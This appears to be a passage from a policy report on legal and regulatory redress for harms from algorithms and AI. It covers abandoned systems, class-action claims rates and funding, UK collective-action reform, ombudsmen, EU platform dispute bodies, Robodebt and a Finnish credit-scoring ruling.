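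Even when a rule binds a local customer, someone needs to check that it is working. The New York police restricted the use of Clearview in 2020, but four years later a fire marshal secretly ran a search for them to identify a student protester.

Britain's regulator fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in 2022 and has spent years defending its right to do so. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and that a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025. Clearview's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026, and the campaign group Privacy International intervened to support the regulator. Clearview denies that it monitors people's behaviour, an activity that would bring it under British law. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as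 monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company also argues that an order to delete data could end its business. If so, the order may be a greater threat to Clearview than the fine.

A regulator may still be able to collect a fine that a company has not yet paid. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million. A court must confirm each fine before it is due. Google has large operations in Ireland, so the regulator should be able to collect if it wins. A well-funded group can wait for an appeal to end, but waiting does not help if the company has no assets in the country to seize.

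Pi and colleagues' conclusion is therefore reasonably sound, as long as it does not imply that a coalition can do nothing without a powerful regulator. A coalition can still look for another court, put pressure on customers or try a different law. The privacy group noyb tried a different law in October 2025, when it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview's executives.

### Why organisations abandon a system

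Johnson and colleagues studied campaigns against 40 algorithms. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them and were still using the other 16. Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Courts forced some to stop, but this took years and was expensive. The Idaho case required more than $40,000 for experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time.

Publicity sometimes worked much faster. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a tool that helped decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The department decided to drop the tool two weeks after the Associated Press published an article about the risk of racial bias in such tools, and after a senator asked questions.

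Organisations tended to abandon consumer products sooner than systems that governments or companies used to judge people, because consumers could see that something was wrong. In 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder. One of the association's vice-presidents accused her of lying, but the post spread widely and the association announced two days later that it would shut the chatbot down. The association could do this easily because little else depended on the chatbot, whereas a benefits office that abandons its algorithm has to find another way to assess everyone's needs.

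Advance notice and access for outside testers also helped. Missouri published its proposed algorithm for allocating home care before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers then worked with nurses to estimate how it would affect 1,200 patients. Pi and colleagues report that reviews uncovered errors and that the state delayed the change. When the state introduced the algorithm in 2024, fewer people lost care than first estimated. This is one of the clearest examples of a benefit from pooling, because a single patient could not have produced such an estimate.

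Few of the organisations explained publicly why they had abandoned a system. Johnson and colleagues, who relied on public sources, acknowledge that costs or pressure from shareholders may have played a part. They did not test statistically whether publicity, or any other factor, made abandonment more likely.

Abandoning a system rarely helped the people it had already harmed, because the organisation usually did not reconsider its past decisions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others. Suppliers could also sell the same product elsewhere. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, the company changed its name and continued to sell to other cities.

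Abandoning a system is also not always an improvement. New Zealand's health service used a tool that took ethnicity into account when ranking patients for surgery, to reduce existing inequalities. A review found the tool ethically justifiable, but the service dropped it in 2024 after critics called it discriminatory. Pi and colleagues count this as abandonment, just as they count the withdrawal of a faulty system.

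### Silence after an incident

Richards and colleagues looked at what happened after harm became public, whether or not anyone abandoned the system. Of the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025, 48 had at least one report that the editors labelled as a response. Of the 163 reports with this label, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest mostly recorded comments that journalists or regulators had obtained, or the reactions of victims, campaigners and politicians. The five official statements contained almost nothing about what the organisation would do differently.

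Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up about 9% of the database but 29% of those that drew a response. Most involved *deepfakes*, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. After fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, the families had nobody obvious to sue, so they pushed for a new law. Parents organised, and a 14-year-old student lobbied politicians. According to Pi and colleagues, the state made deceptive deepfakes a crime in 2025.

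Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies take harm to organisations more seriously than harm to individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay sent racist messages to users, but started a formal investigation when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Two incidents at one company are not much evidence, but if the pattern is real, people may get a better response simply because an organisation complains for them.

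### Why there is no success rate

The three studies agree that organisations seldom explain themselves voluntarily, that public attention helps but is often not enough, and that legal powers matter most when an organisation refuses to cooperate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three used the AI Incident Database, and 14 of Pi and colleagues' 43 case summaries cite Johnson and colleagues.

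Organisations abandoned 60% of the algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' study. Pi and colleagues record abandonment in 16 of their 43 disputes, or 37%, and compensation in only six. These percentages may not show how often challenges succeed in general, because they depend on which cases the researchers chose, and both teams preferred well-documented ones. Johnson and colleagues also counted a system as abandoned if just one of its users had given it up.

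Suppose there were 1,000 campaigns against algorithms and 100 succeeded. If half of the successes but only 5% of the failures attracted enough coverage to enter a collection, the collection would contain 50 successes and 45 failures, suggesting a success rate of 53% instead of the true 10%. A collection could also understate the success rate, because an organisation that quietly corrects a mistake after a complaint may never appear in the news.

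*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) studied government systems that had been cancelled, 61 of them according to Carnegie UK (2022), which helped to publish the research. Such a collection can suggest why governments cancel systems, but it contains no failed campaigns for comparison, so adding more cases of the same kind would not show how often challenges succeed. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to list challenges when they begin and follow all of them to the end, including those that people drop.

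## What collective claims pay, and who funds them

Nobody knows how often challenges to automated systems succeed, but there are better records of what people receive once a group has won money. *Settlement administrators*, the firms that contact class members and send out payments, count the notices, claims and cheques. Nearly all the published figures come from ordinary consumer disputes, such as those over bank fees. They are still a useful guide, because members of a class action over an AI system may also have to decide whether to fill in a form for a modest sum.

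### How many people claim

The most detailed figures come from *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency. FTC staff ordered seven large administrators to supply data on the biggest consumer settlements they had handled, mostly from 2013 to 2015. The final sample contained 149 settlements.

The *claims rate* is the share of people entitled to settlement money who ask for it. The FTC approximated this by dividing the number of claims by the number of people sent a notice. In the 116 settlements with usable figures, the median rate was 9%. The average weighted by the number of people notified was only 4%, because the largest settlements tended to have low rates.

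| Main type of notice | Median claims rate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sent by post | 16% | 10% |
| Postcard with a claim form | 12% | 10% |
| Postcard without a claim form | 5% | 5% |
| Email | 2% | 3% |

The low rate for email is a bad sign for disputes over hiring software or online platforms, where an email address may be the only contact detail available. In ten settlements with data on email opening, recipients opened 14% of the emails. But the table does not prove that paper works better, since companies that can send packets may know their customers better.

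After the FTC's staff adjusted for some of these differences, claims rates were still about seven percentage points lower with email than with packets, and about six points higher when administrators contacted people more than once. Rates were about ten points higher when notices prominently offered money in plain English. Larger payments were not associated with higher claims rates, perhaps because about a third of the notices gave no estimate of the amount.

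Only 0.01% of people notified of a settlement left the class, and 0.0003% objected. A judge should not take this as approval, since most people probably never read the notice.

### Why people ignore settlement emails

In January 2018 the FTC tested settlement emails on 8,000 members of an online survey panel. Each participant saw a picture of an inbox with ten messages, one of them about a settlement with a fictional company, and chose which they would open. They then read a version of the settlement email and answered questions about it. The FTC randomly varied the sender, subject line, format and use of a court seal.

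Just over half of participants said they would open an email with the subject line "Notice of Refund", compared with 27% when the subject line was the name of the lawsuit. But more people correctly understood the email's purpose when they saw the lawsuit's name (48% against 40%). Mentioning the $100 refund in the subject line reduced the share who would open the email from 40% to 36%. It also reduced the share who understood the email's purpose from 44% to 32%, mainly because more people thought it was an advertisement.

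A long, formal email was better than two shorter versions at showing that it was about a settlement or refund. The shortest version was slightly better at explaining what to do next, but only 44% of the people who saw it understood. Most participants knew they had to fill in a claim form, but many also wrongly believed, for example, that they should complain to the company or that the refund would arrive automatically. A court seal made little difference.

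The participants were paid volunteers looking at pictures, so the comparisons between versions are more reliable than the percentages. The FTC also asked them to imagine that the emails came from companies they had dealt with. A job applicant who has never heard of Eightfold would have more reason to suspect a scam.

### Forms and automatic payments

In a *claims-made* settlement, people receive money only if they submit a claim. This may be unavoidable if the company does not know who its customers were or what they bought. If the company has good records, the administrator can pay everyone automatically. In the FTC's sample, people cashed 55% of the cheques sent automatically and 77% of those sent in response to a claim, but far fewer people received a cheque when they had to claim it.

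*Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices, redress methods*, a post by the American consumer group Public Citizen, concludes from these figures that settlements should avoid claim forms where possible. The two Robodebt settlements support this conclusion. The first paid people automatically, while only about a third of the class registered for the second.

However, the claims rate does not show how much the company pays. The table assumes that a million people are each entitled to $20, and it leaves out legal fees. It uses the FTC's average of 55% for automatic cheques and assumes that 4% of people make a valid claim when they have to.

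| Type of settlement | People paid | Each receives | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment | 550,000 | $20 | $11 million to $20 million, depending on who gets the uncashed money |
| Claim form, with claimants sharing a fixed $20 million | 40,000 | $500 | $20 million |
| Claim form, with the company keeping unclaimed money | 40,000 | $20 | $800,000 |

The two claims-made settlements have the same claims rate, but one costs the company 25 times as much. The terms also affect how large the lawyers' fee looks. A fee of $5 million would be a quarter of a $20 million fund, but more than six times what members receive in the last row. Some American judges base the fee on the amount a company makes available, while others base it on what members collect.

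### Who produced the other studies

In its *Arbitration Study* (2015), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator of consumer finance, examined 419 settlements approved between 2008 and 2012. The median claims rate was 8% in the 105 settlements where the CFPB could calculate one, close to the FTC's figure. But at least 34 million people were paid or due to be paid, many more than that rate would suggest, largely because about 130 settlements paid at least some people automatically. Where the CFPB could compare fees with payments, lawyers received 24% of the cash that companies paid out.

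The CFPB also found that, in six consumer finance markets, only about 25 arbitrations a year involved a consumer acting alone to claim $1,000 or less. Consumers won a total of $172,433 and had $189,107 of debt cancelled in all the arbitrations filed in 2010 and 2011 where an arbitrator ruled and the CFPB could find the result. Hardly anyone seems to pursue a small claim alone, although these figures leave out private settlements.

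Business groups interpreted the study differently. Citing a letter from three trade associations, Consumer Finance Monitor (2015) pointed out that 60% of the 562 class actions in another part of the study brought no benefit to the class, and only 15% ended in a class settlement. According to the CFPB, that 60% includes 25% in which the named plaintiffs settled for themselves and 35% that ended in ways that may indicate such a settlement. Other people could usually still sue, because no court had certified a class, but few were likely to.

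The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected that a group of settlements over bank overdraft fees dominated the CFPB's evidence on compensation. This is a fair reason not to apply the totals to other disputes, since banks know exactly whom they charged. The CFPB also had an interest in the debate, because it later proposed restricting companies' ability to block class actions with arbitration clauses.

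Law firms that defend companies have produced some of the most critical studies of class actions. One such firm, Mayer Brown, examined employee and consumer class actions filed in 2009 for the Institute for Legal Reform's *Class Action Study*, which is hosted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. According to the FTC, Mayer Brown found 40 settlements but had participation rates for only six. Those rates ranged from almost zero to 99%, and six settlements are too few to support a general conclusion.

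Jones Day (2020) used a larger sample, 110 federal consumer fraud settlements from 2010 to 2018. The firm's later update, *An Empirical Analysis of Federal Consumer Fraud Class Action Settlements*, says the data showed that lawyers were frequently the main beneficiaries. This was not true of the CFPB's settlements overall, but it can be true of fraud cases because a company that sells through shops often has no list of buyers, so people have to submit claims.

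Academic work is also limited. The FTC cites a 2015 study in which Brian Fitzpatrick and Robert Gilbert examined 15 overdraft settlements. Only two required people to file claims, and those two compensated 1.8% and 7.4% of class members. In Bloomberg Law's *Class Settlement Portal, Other Innovations Could Improve Payouts* (2019), Fitzpatrick called the FTC's study by far the best on claims rates.

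### Newer figures and false claims

There appears to be no later study of consumer settlements on the same scale. Yavorsky, Gemayel and Nguyen, in *Approved Claims Rates in Securities Class Actions*, examined more than 350 settlements with investors from 2015 to 2024. In the median case, approved claims covered about 44% of the estimated losses, with no clear trend over time. This figure is a share of money rather than of people, and large investors have records and staff to file claims, so it is little help in predicting how many job applicants would claim.

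Fraud has also made recent claims rates harder to interpret. According to Western Alliance Bancorporation's *2025 Digital Payments Research Report* (2025), the number of settlement claims with strong signs of fraud rose from about 400,000 in 2021 to 81 million in 2023, then fell to 48 million in 2024. These figures are only a rough guide, because the company sells payment services for settlements and the counts depend on detection software. Still, a high claims rate may now reflect automated false claims. Stricter checks can stop these, but they make claiming harder for real members.

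Better data could come from the courts. Lawyers use the Northern District of California's *Post-Distribution Accounting Form* (2024) to report the size of the class, the number of claims and the claims rate after a settlement pays out. The Workday case is in that court, so a settlement could provide some of the first figures for a dispute over hiring software.

### Who pays for the case

American class actions mostly rely on *contingency fees*, which lawyers receive only if the case brings in money. Each side normally pays its own costs, so lawyers who lose go unpaid and bear their own expenses but do not pay the defendant's lawyers. As in the contest model, a lawyer paid a percentage of the proceeds may spend less on the case than the class members want.

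In England the loser usually has to pay much of the winner's legal bill, known as *adverse costs*. Someone who represents millions of people could be bankrupted over a claim worth £50 to them. A *litigation funder*, an investor such as Omni Bridgeway in the Robodebt case, can take on this risk or buy insurance against it. The funder loses its investment if the case fails, so it needs a large return from cases that succeed.

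Funders have little reason to pay for a ruling that brings in no money, as in *Lloyd v Google*. An order to stop using a biased algorithm is one such ruling, so unions, charities and public legal services remain important for cases that mainly seek to change a system.

Courts also have to decide what happens to money that a company must pay but the people it harmed do not claim. American judges sometimes give it to a charity whose work relates to the dispute, a practice known as *cy-près*. In British opt-out competition claims, unclaimed damages go to the Access to Justice Foundation, which supports free legal help.

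### Britain's opt-out competition claims

Britain has allowed opt-out claims over breaches of competition law since 2015. A specialist court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, certifies the claims and approves settlements. The government originally estimated that the system would cost businesses £30.8 million a year, including compensation. By August 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Opt-out collective actions regime review* (2025), claimants were seeking tens of billions of pounds and legal fees had reached hundreds of millions.

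Only one case had gone to judgment by then, and the defendant, BT, won. In October 2025 the tribunal ruled against Apple over its App Store charges, in a case worth up to about £1.5 billion, and Apple challenged the decision. Much of the spending so far has been on unfinished cases, so comparing total costs with early payouts makes the system look worse than it may turn out to be.

The payouts have been small, though. Walter Merricks, a former financial ombudsman, sued Mastercard over card fees on behalf of more than 40 million people and originally sought about £14 billion. The case settled for £200 million, of which £100 million was for the class. The department expected people who claimed to receive about £45 each, and no more than £70. At £45 each, the £100 million would cover about 2.2 million people, or roughly one in 20 of the class. Take-up was also limited in a settlement over train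 fares, according to *Distribution by design* by Join the Claim, a website that promotes group claims.

In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *PACCAR* that an agreement to pay a funder a percentage of the damages was a *damages-based agreement*, a type of contingency fee that the law bans in opt-out competition claims. This made many existing funding agreements unenforceable, so funders rewrote them to base their return on how much they had invested.

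The change can leave members worse off. Suppose a funder invests £10 million and the case settles for £40 million. A funder entitled to 25% of the settlement would receive £10 million, while one entitled to three times its investment would receive £30 million. Holding out for £120 million would triple the first funder's payment but add nothing to the second's. A funder paid a percentage therefore has more reason to seek a better settlement for everyone.

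### The proposals of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 the government proposed lifting the ban on damages-based agreements in these claims. It had heard that dependence on funders left the system "vulnerable", according to New Law Journal's *Funding for opt-out claims under consultation* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026) describes several other proposals that would make claims harder or riskier to bring:

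- The tribunal would certify a claim only if it had sufficient prospects of success and its likely benefits justified the cost.
- Claimants who rejected a reasonable settlement offer could have to pay more of the other side's costs.
- Claimants would pay a filing fee linked to the value of the claim, up to a limit.

The consultation closed on 25 September. Mayer Brown supports closer scrutiny of claims at the start because even a weak one is expensive to defend. Businesses also complain that lawyers present other grievances as competition claims. BCLP's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026) reports that the government agreed this makes cases more complicated but decided for now not to change which claims qualify. The complaint is also evidence of unmet demand, since people with data protection or consumer claims have no opt-out procedure of their own.

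Class representatives blame defendants for much of the expense. In Litigation Funding's *Collective response* (2025), a network chaired by Merricks called for closer monitoring of defendants' costs. Under the proposed cost-benefit test, a defendant that spends heavily could make a sound claim look disproportionate. But the Collective Redress Lawyers Association welcomed the government's proposals as "measured and sensible", according to Solicitors Journal's *Changes to collective actions regime raise concerns over access to justice*.

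Funders argue that consumers and small businesses often have no other realistic way to hold a large company to account. The Solicitors Journal article also reports the objection that making funders wait until class members have been paid could discourage investment in good cases. But waiting would give funders a reason to make it easy for class members to claim.

The tribunal is trying to address the distrust the FTC found in its experiment. It plans a web page where people can check whether a claims website is genuine, according to Legal Futures, a legal news site.

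The government has also asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, whether Britain should have a separate class action for consumers. According to New Law Journal's *Class action overhaul?* (2026), the commission planned to start in the autumn and invited initial views until 30 October. It will consider how to fund claims and distribute damages, and whether there is unmet demand. A new procedure might help borrowers or platform users, but unless it goes beyond consumer law, it would probably leave out job applicants and welfare recipients, as the EU's Representative Actions Directive does.

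### Compensation and deterrence

A collective claim can compensate people for past harm or deter companies from causing more. How well it compensates them depends on how many people receive money and how much of their loss the money covers. Most studies report only how many people were paid, so readers cannot tell how much of a person's loss was covered by $69, the typical payment in the FTC's median settlement.

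Deterrence depends on what a company expects to pay if it breaks the law, including legal fees and money for charity. A settlement with a 4% claims rate can therefore be a strong deterrent if the company has to pay the full amount however few people claim. But none of these studies measured whether companies behaved better afterwards. The CFPB noted that some settlements required companies to change their business practices, but court records rarely included a value for those changes.

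The CFPB's study suggests that private lawsuits challenge conduct that regulators miss. It found no matching government action for 66% of a group of class actions that included all the settlements above $10 million. Where it found both kinds of action, the private lawyers had usually sued first. This makes it more plausible that private lawsuits deter misconduct, although some of them may have been over conduct that regulators had good reason to ignore.

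Businesses argue that customers ultimately pay for class actions through higher prices. The CFPB tested this after several credit card companies dropped their arbitration clauses, which exposed them to more class actions. It found no statistically significant rise in their prices compared with those of other card companies, and no sign that they lent less. The result may not apply to smaller firms, or to claims large enough to threaten a company's survival.

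The prospect of being sued can also discourage companies from admitting wrongdoing. British regulators offer leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that reports it, but Mayer Brown notes that the main type of leniency application fell from an average of 21 a year in 2014–16 to eight in 2022–24. The government has proposed protecting companies that report first from damages claims, which would leave victims to recover their losses from the other cartel members. A similar exemption for a company that disclosed bias in its software would be harder to justify, because there may be no one else to compensate the people harmed.

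## Ombudsmen and dispute settlement bodies

A lawyer or funder will rarely take a case over £50, but an ombudsman or dispute body often can, because the complainant pays little or nothing and the taxpayer or the organisation under investigation covers the cost. Complainants don't need to know the law. They describe what happened, and the body's staff request the records, assess them and work out which rules apply. The same staff may see hundreds of complaints about one company, so they gain some of the experience that Galanter attributed to repeat players. How much this helps depends largely on whether the body can make an organisation hand over its records and obey its decision.

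### Binding decisions in British finance

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can do both. It settles disputes between consumers and firms such as banks, insurers and lenders. A customer first complains to the firm, which usually has eight weeks to respond. If the customer is still unhappy, an investigator at the service gathers evidence from both sides and suggests an outcome. Either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision.

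The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, so a customer can sometimes win without proving that the firm broke the law. The decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court. The service can also demand documents, and a court can punish a firm that refuses to supply them. A lender therefore can't defeat a complaint about an automated refusal by withholding the file.

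Firms fund the service through an annual levy and a fee for each case beyond a small free allowance. In 2025 the fee was £650, regardless of who won. A firm that receives a £100 complaint can therefore save money by settling, even if it did nothing wrong. This incentive helps people with small claims but also rewards weak complaints, especially when claims companies file them in bulk. Since April 2025 the service has charged professional representatives £250 a case after their first ten each year, and it returns most of this if the customer wins.

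The Financial Ombudsman Service is better suited to settling individual complaints than to changing a system. An ombudsman can tell a lender to compensate a customer or reconsider an application, but generally leaves the lender to choose its own lending criteria. A lender could therefore keep using a biased scoring model after many customers had complained successfully. Wider change usually comes from the regulator. In January 2024 the service published decisions in favour of two customers over car loans on which brokers earned more by charging higher interest, and the Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of the whole market. In October 2025, after a Supreme Court ruling, the regulator proposed a compensation scheme for about 14 million loans.

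Ombudsmen who oversee governments can usually only make recommendations. In 2024 Britain's parliamentary ombudsman found that the government had been too slow to write to women about a rise in their pension age, and recommended compensation. The government apologised for the delay but refused to pay.

### Europe's dispute bodies for online platforms

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets people take a dispute with a platform to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. They can do this if the platform removed their post, suspended their account or left up a post they reported. The platform pays the body's fee, so complaining is free. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind either side.

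Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, is one of the busiest of these bodies. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), certified it in September 2024 for five years. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn*, the centre began with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its own content decisions. The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, used to be a director at the board. These links are a reason to watch for capture by Meta, although the centre has publicly criticised the company.

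The centre asks the platform for the disputed content. The centre's reviewers then decide whether the platform followed its own rules, and they take human rights into account. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre may make a *default decision*, ruling for the user without judging the content. A decision takes 65 days on average.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, and it decided about 10,200. In 72% of these decisions the platform had not sent the content, so the user won by default. Reviewers saw the content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

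| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of the user's content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove someone else's content | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

If default decisions count as wins, users won about 88% of the time. But a default decision shows only that the platform didn't supply the material, not that it made a mistake.

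As with insurance appeals, the 59% overturn rate is not an error rate, and platforms also affect which disputes the reviewers can examine. Three groups that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes and won 68% of them. Without those disputes, the overturn rate would be about 54%. The rate also varied by subject. Reviewers disagreed with 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, but with only 31% of those on misinformation.

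The process helped people who had lost an account the least, although they may also have lost their income or contact with friends. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent it the content in fewer than 100 of them.

### What happens after a user wins

Some decisions do produce results. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude that complied with its rules. The centre agreed, and Meta restored the photograph in March 2026. TikTok also told the centre that it had followed a decision in favour of a Romanian user suspended for hate speech.

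Other users won their cases but saw no change. International Media Support, a non-profit, complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to fake a newsreader's words about the war in Ukraine. The centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April 2026. The three groups that campaign against hate speech received more than 1,000 decisions, and the centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. In the other cases, the platforms rejected the decision or did not reply.

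The centre does not consistently find out what platforms do next. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has better records. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in 64.9% of its cases, platforms ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended. The share was close to 90% for TikTok but about 13% for Meta's platforms. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change.

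A second measure counts only cases in which the complainant got what they wanted. That share was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% on Meta's platforms. Yet across all platforms, User Rights found the original decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it completed. As at the Appeals Centre, many of these wins were procedural. In disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, User Rights decided 66% without all the information it needed, nearly always in the user's favour.

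Niklas Eder and Agata Russo work for User Rights, and their three co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells content moderation software and advice. User Rights also chose how to measure its own success. Both organisations stand to gain if more people use dispute bodies, so independent figures would be valuable. Still, a body that wanted to exaggerate its influence would be unlikely to report that fewer than 7% of complainants against Meta got what they wanted.

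Meta's own figures cover only Facebook in the first half of 2025, so they are not directly comparable. Meta (2025) reports that it received 491 decisions from dispute bodies, 295 of which reversed its original decision, and that it implemented 32%. If the 32% refers to those reversals, about 94 users benefited. In the same six months, Facebook restored more than 860,000 accounts through its internal appeals.

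Users can therefore win often without much changing. A platform that ignores a decision still owes the fee, but it does not have to restore the post, pay the user or review similar cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service upholds a much smaller share of complaints, roughly a third in 2024–25, but a customer who wins there can make the firm comply.

The possibility of outside review can help users even before the outside body issues a decision. User Rights passes each complaint to the platform, which can then reverse its original decision. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, although the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Some users evidently only needed someone to look at their case again.

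### Why platforms withhold content

Platforms sometimes tell the Appeals Centre that they cannot find the disputed content. The centre replies that it has sent all the details they agreed were necessary. But the problem may be partly technical, because large platforms can keep their records in several systems that do not work well together. Austria's dispute body reports that a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

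Privacy is another explanation. A YouTube spokesperson said in 2025 that the Appeals Centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary" for YouTube to share users' data, according to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025). YouTube and the Appeals Centre later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began to send content. In a submission to the EU's data protection board, Meta complained that nobody had settled how platforms could share data with dispute bodies and still comply with the GDPR.

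The privacy concern is reasonable, because a reviewer may need to read a whole conversation to understand one comment, and the other people in it have not agreed to take part in the dispute. The dispute bodies answer that the duty to cooperate gives platforms a legal basis for sharing what a case requires. Their joint association, the ODS Network, asked regulators to confirm this in *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026). YouTube's agreement suggests that privacy need not prevent review altogether.

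Platforms also argue that many disputes fall outside Article 21, which covers decisions about information that users provide. They say it does not cover suspensions for a user's behaviour. The network accepts this for conduct such as phishing, or running several accounts to inflate a post's popularity. But it says platforms have used the argument to exclude thousands of cases, including suspensions for repeatedly posting banned content. It quotes one refusal in which the platform cited a breach of policies on "account integrity and authenticity" without describing what the user did.

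A broad exception for behaviour would leave little to review. Facebook closed about 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025 and classified 98% of these closures under account integrity. Software made almost all the decisions. Most of the accounts were probably fake, and nobody would have disputed their closure. But when the software mistakes a real person's account for a fake one, that person needs someone outside Facebook to check the evidence.

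Another objection is that a dispute ends when the restriction does. In an example from the network, a platform removed a post about a candidate five days before an election and restored it two days after the vote. It then refused to take part in the dispute because the restriction had expired. If regulators accepted this argument, platforms could avoid review of short restrictions even when their timing caused harm.

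The network presents only one side, and it chose which refusals to quote. Its members also earn fees from disputes, including those that end by default, so they have a financial reason to interpret their remit broadly. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that companies will capture such bodies. National regulators, which certify the bodies and oversee their fees, could also settle which cases qualify. Giving the bodies a power to demand documents, like the Financial Ombudsman Service's, would address the default decisions more directly.

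### Finding the bodies and using the pattern

Most users never reach a dispute body. On one platform, according to the network, a user who has lost an internal appeal must click on "Information for people in the EU" to learn that such bodies exist, and then follow a link to the European Commission's website. Hughes (2026) writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the Appeals Centre received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024. On 28 May 2026, the day it published its second report, it received 128, a record for cases from individuals in a single day. Publicity seems to help, but 128 cases a day is still tiny compared with the number of decisions platforms make.

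Campaign groups can bring many disputes at once and show patterns that one user reporting a single post could not. The Slovak group digiQ reported posts that attacked Roma, migrants, LGBTQI+ people and religious minorities. Reviewers disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the digiQ cases they examined. Most of the posts were in Slovak, and they had either got past the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed.

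The Appeals Centre gave evidence from digiQ and two other groups to the European Commission and national regulators for a report on systemic risks. The Digital Services Act lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions as one way for very large platforms to reduce such risks. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act. A decision that a platform ignores may therefore still be useful as evidence. But the centre rules only on individual posts, so a regulator has to decide whether a pattern across cases amounts to a breach.

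HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, took a similar approach. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it reported illegal content to very large platforms, then tried their complaint systems and the dispute bodies, and found serious deficiencies. Like digiQ, it is a campaign group with its own views on what platforms should remove, so its cases are better evidence of how the process works than of how often platforms make mistakes.

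### What the ombudsman missed in Robodebt

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees the federal government, can demand documents and start an investigation without a complaint, but can only recommend changes. The office investigated the Robodebt scheme in early 2017, after many complaints.

The ombudsman's April 2017 report concentrated on how the government treated people. It examined whether the letters were clear, whether people could get help by telephone and whether it was reasonable to expect them to find old payslips. The ombudsman recommended better letters and more support for vulnerable people, and the department agreed. These changes made it easier to respond to a debt notice, but the government continued to use averaging.

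The report did not resolve whether the law allowed the government to calculate debts this way. It described the debts as accurate based on the information the department had at the time. For someone with irregular earnings, this meant only that the computer had done the sums correctly using the wrong figures. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. A follow-up in 2019 checked progress on the recommendations and again left the legal question open.

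The royal commission concluded in 2023 that officials had misled the ombudsman's office during the first investigation. It also criticised the office for working so closely with the department on the text of the report, and for adopting wording that officials suggested. The commission recommended that officials be legally required to help the ombudsman, that the ombudsman have stronger powers to obtain records, and that the office keep a log of its communications with any department it investigates.

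Misleading answers explain only part of the failure. The office knew that people were questioning whether averaging was lawful, and tribunal members had begun to reject it in individual cases. An ombudsman who cannot overrule a department can still say publicly that a practice appears unlawful. Such a statement in 2017 might have encouraged a test case two years before Victoria Legal Aid brought one. The ombudsman instead described the debts as accurate, which made the scheme easier to defend.

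The office has since been more willing to consider legality. In 2025 it reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers, because an automated process did not allow for a discretion that Parliament had introduced in 2022.

### How Finland's equality body stopped a credit score

The Finnish credit case that Hakkarainen describes had a better result. In 2015 a man tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi refused, although he had no record of missed payments. The lender had scored him using statistics about people with similar characteristics, without assessing his own income or credit history. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

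Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal prohibited the lender from using this method and threatened it with a €100,000 fine if it continued. The man did not have to work out which characteristics had counted against him or pay for a lawsuit. The tribunal could not award him compensation, so he would have had to go to court for that.

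The ombudsman could investigate and bring the case to the tribunal, which could issue a binding order, so one person's complaint could protect later applicants to the same lender. The scoring was simple enough to explain in terms of points, but a model that inferred sex or language from hundreds of other details would take much more technical work to explain.

### Access to AI records under Article 77

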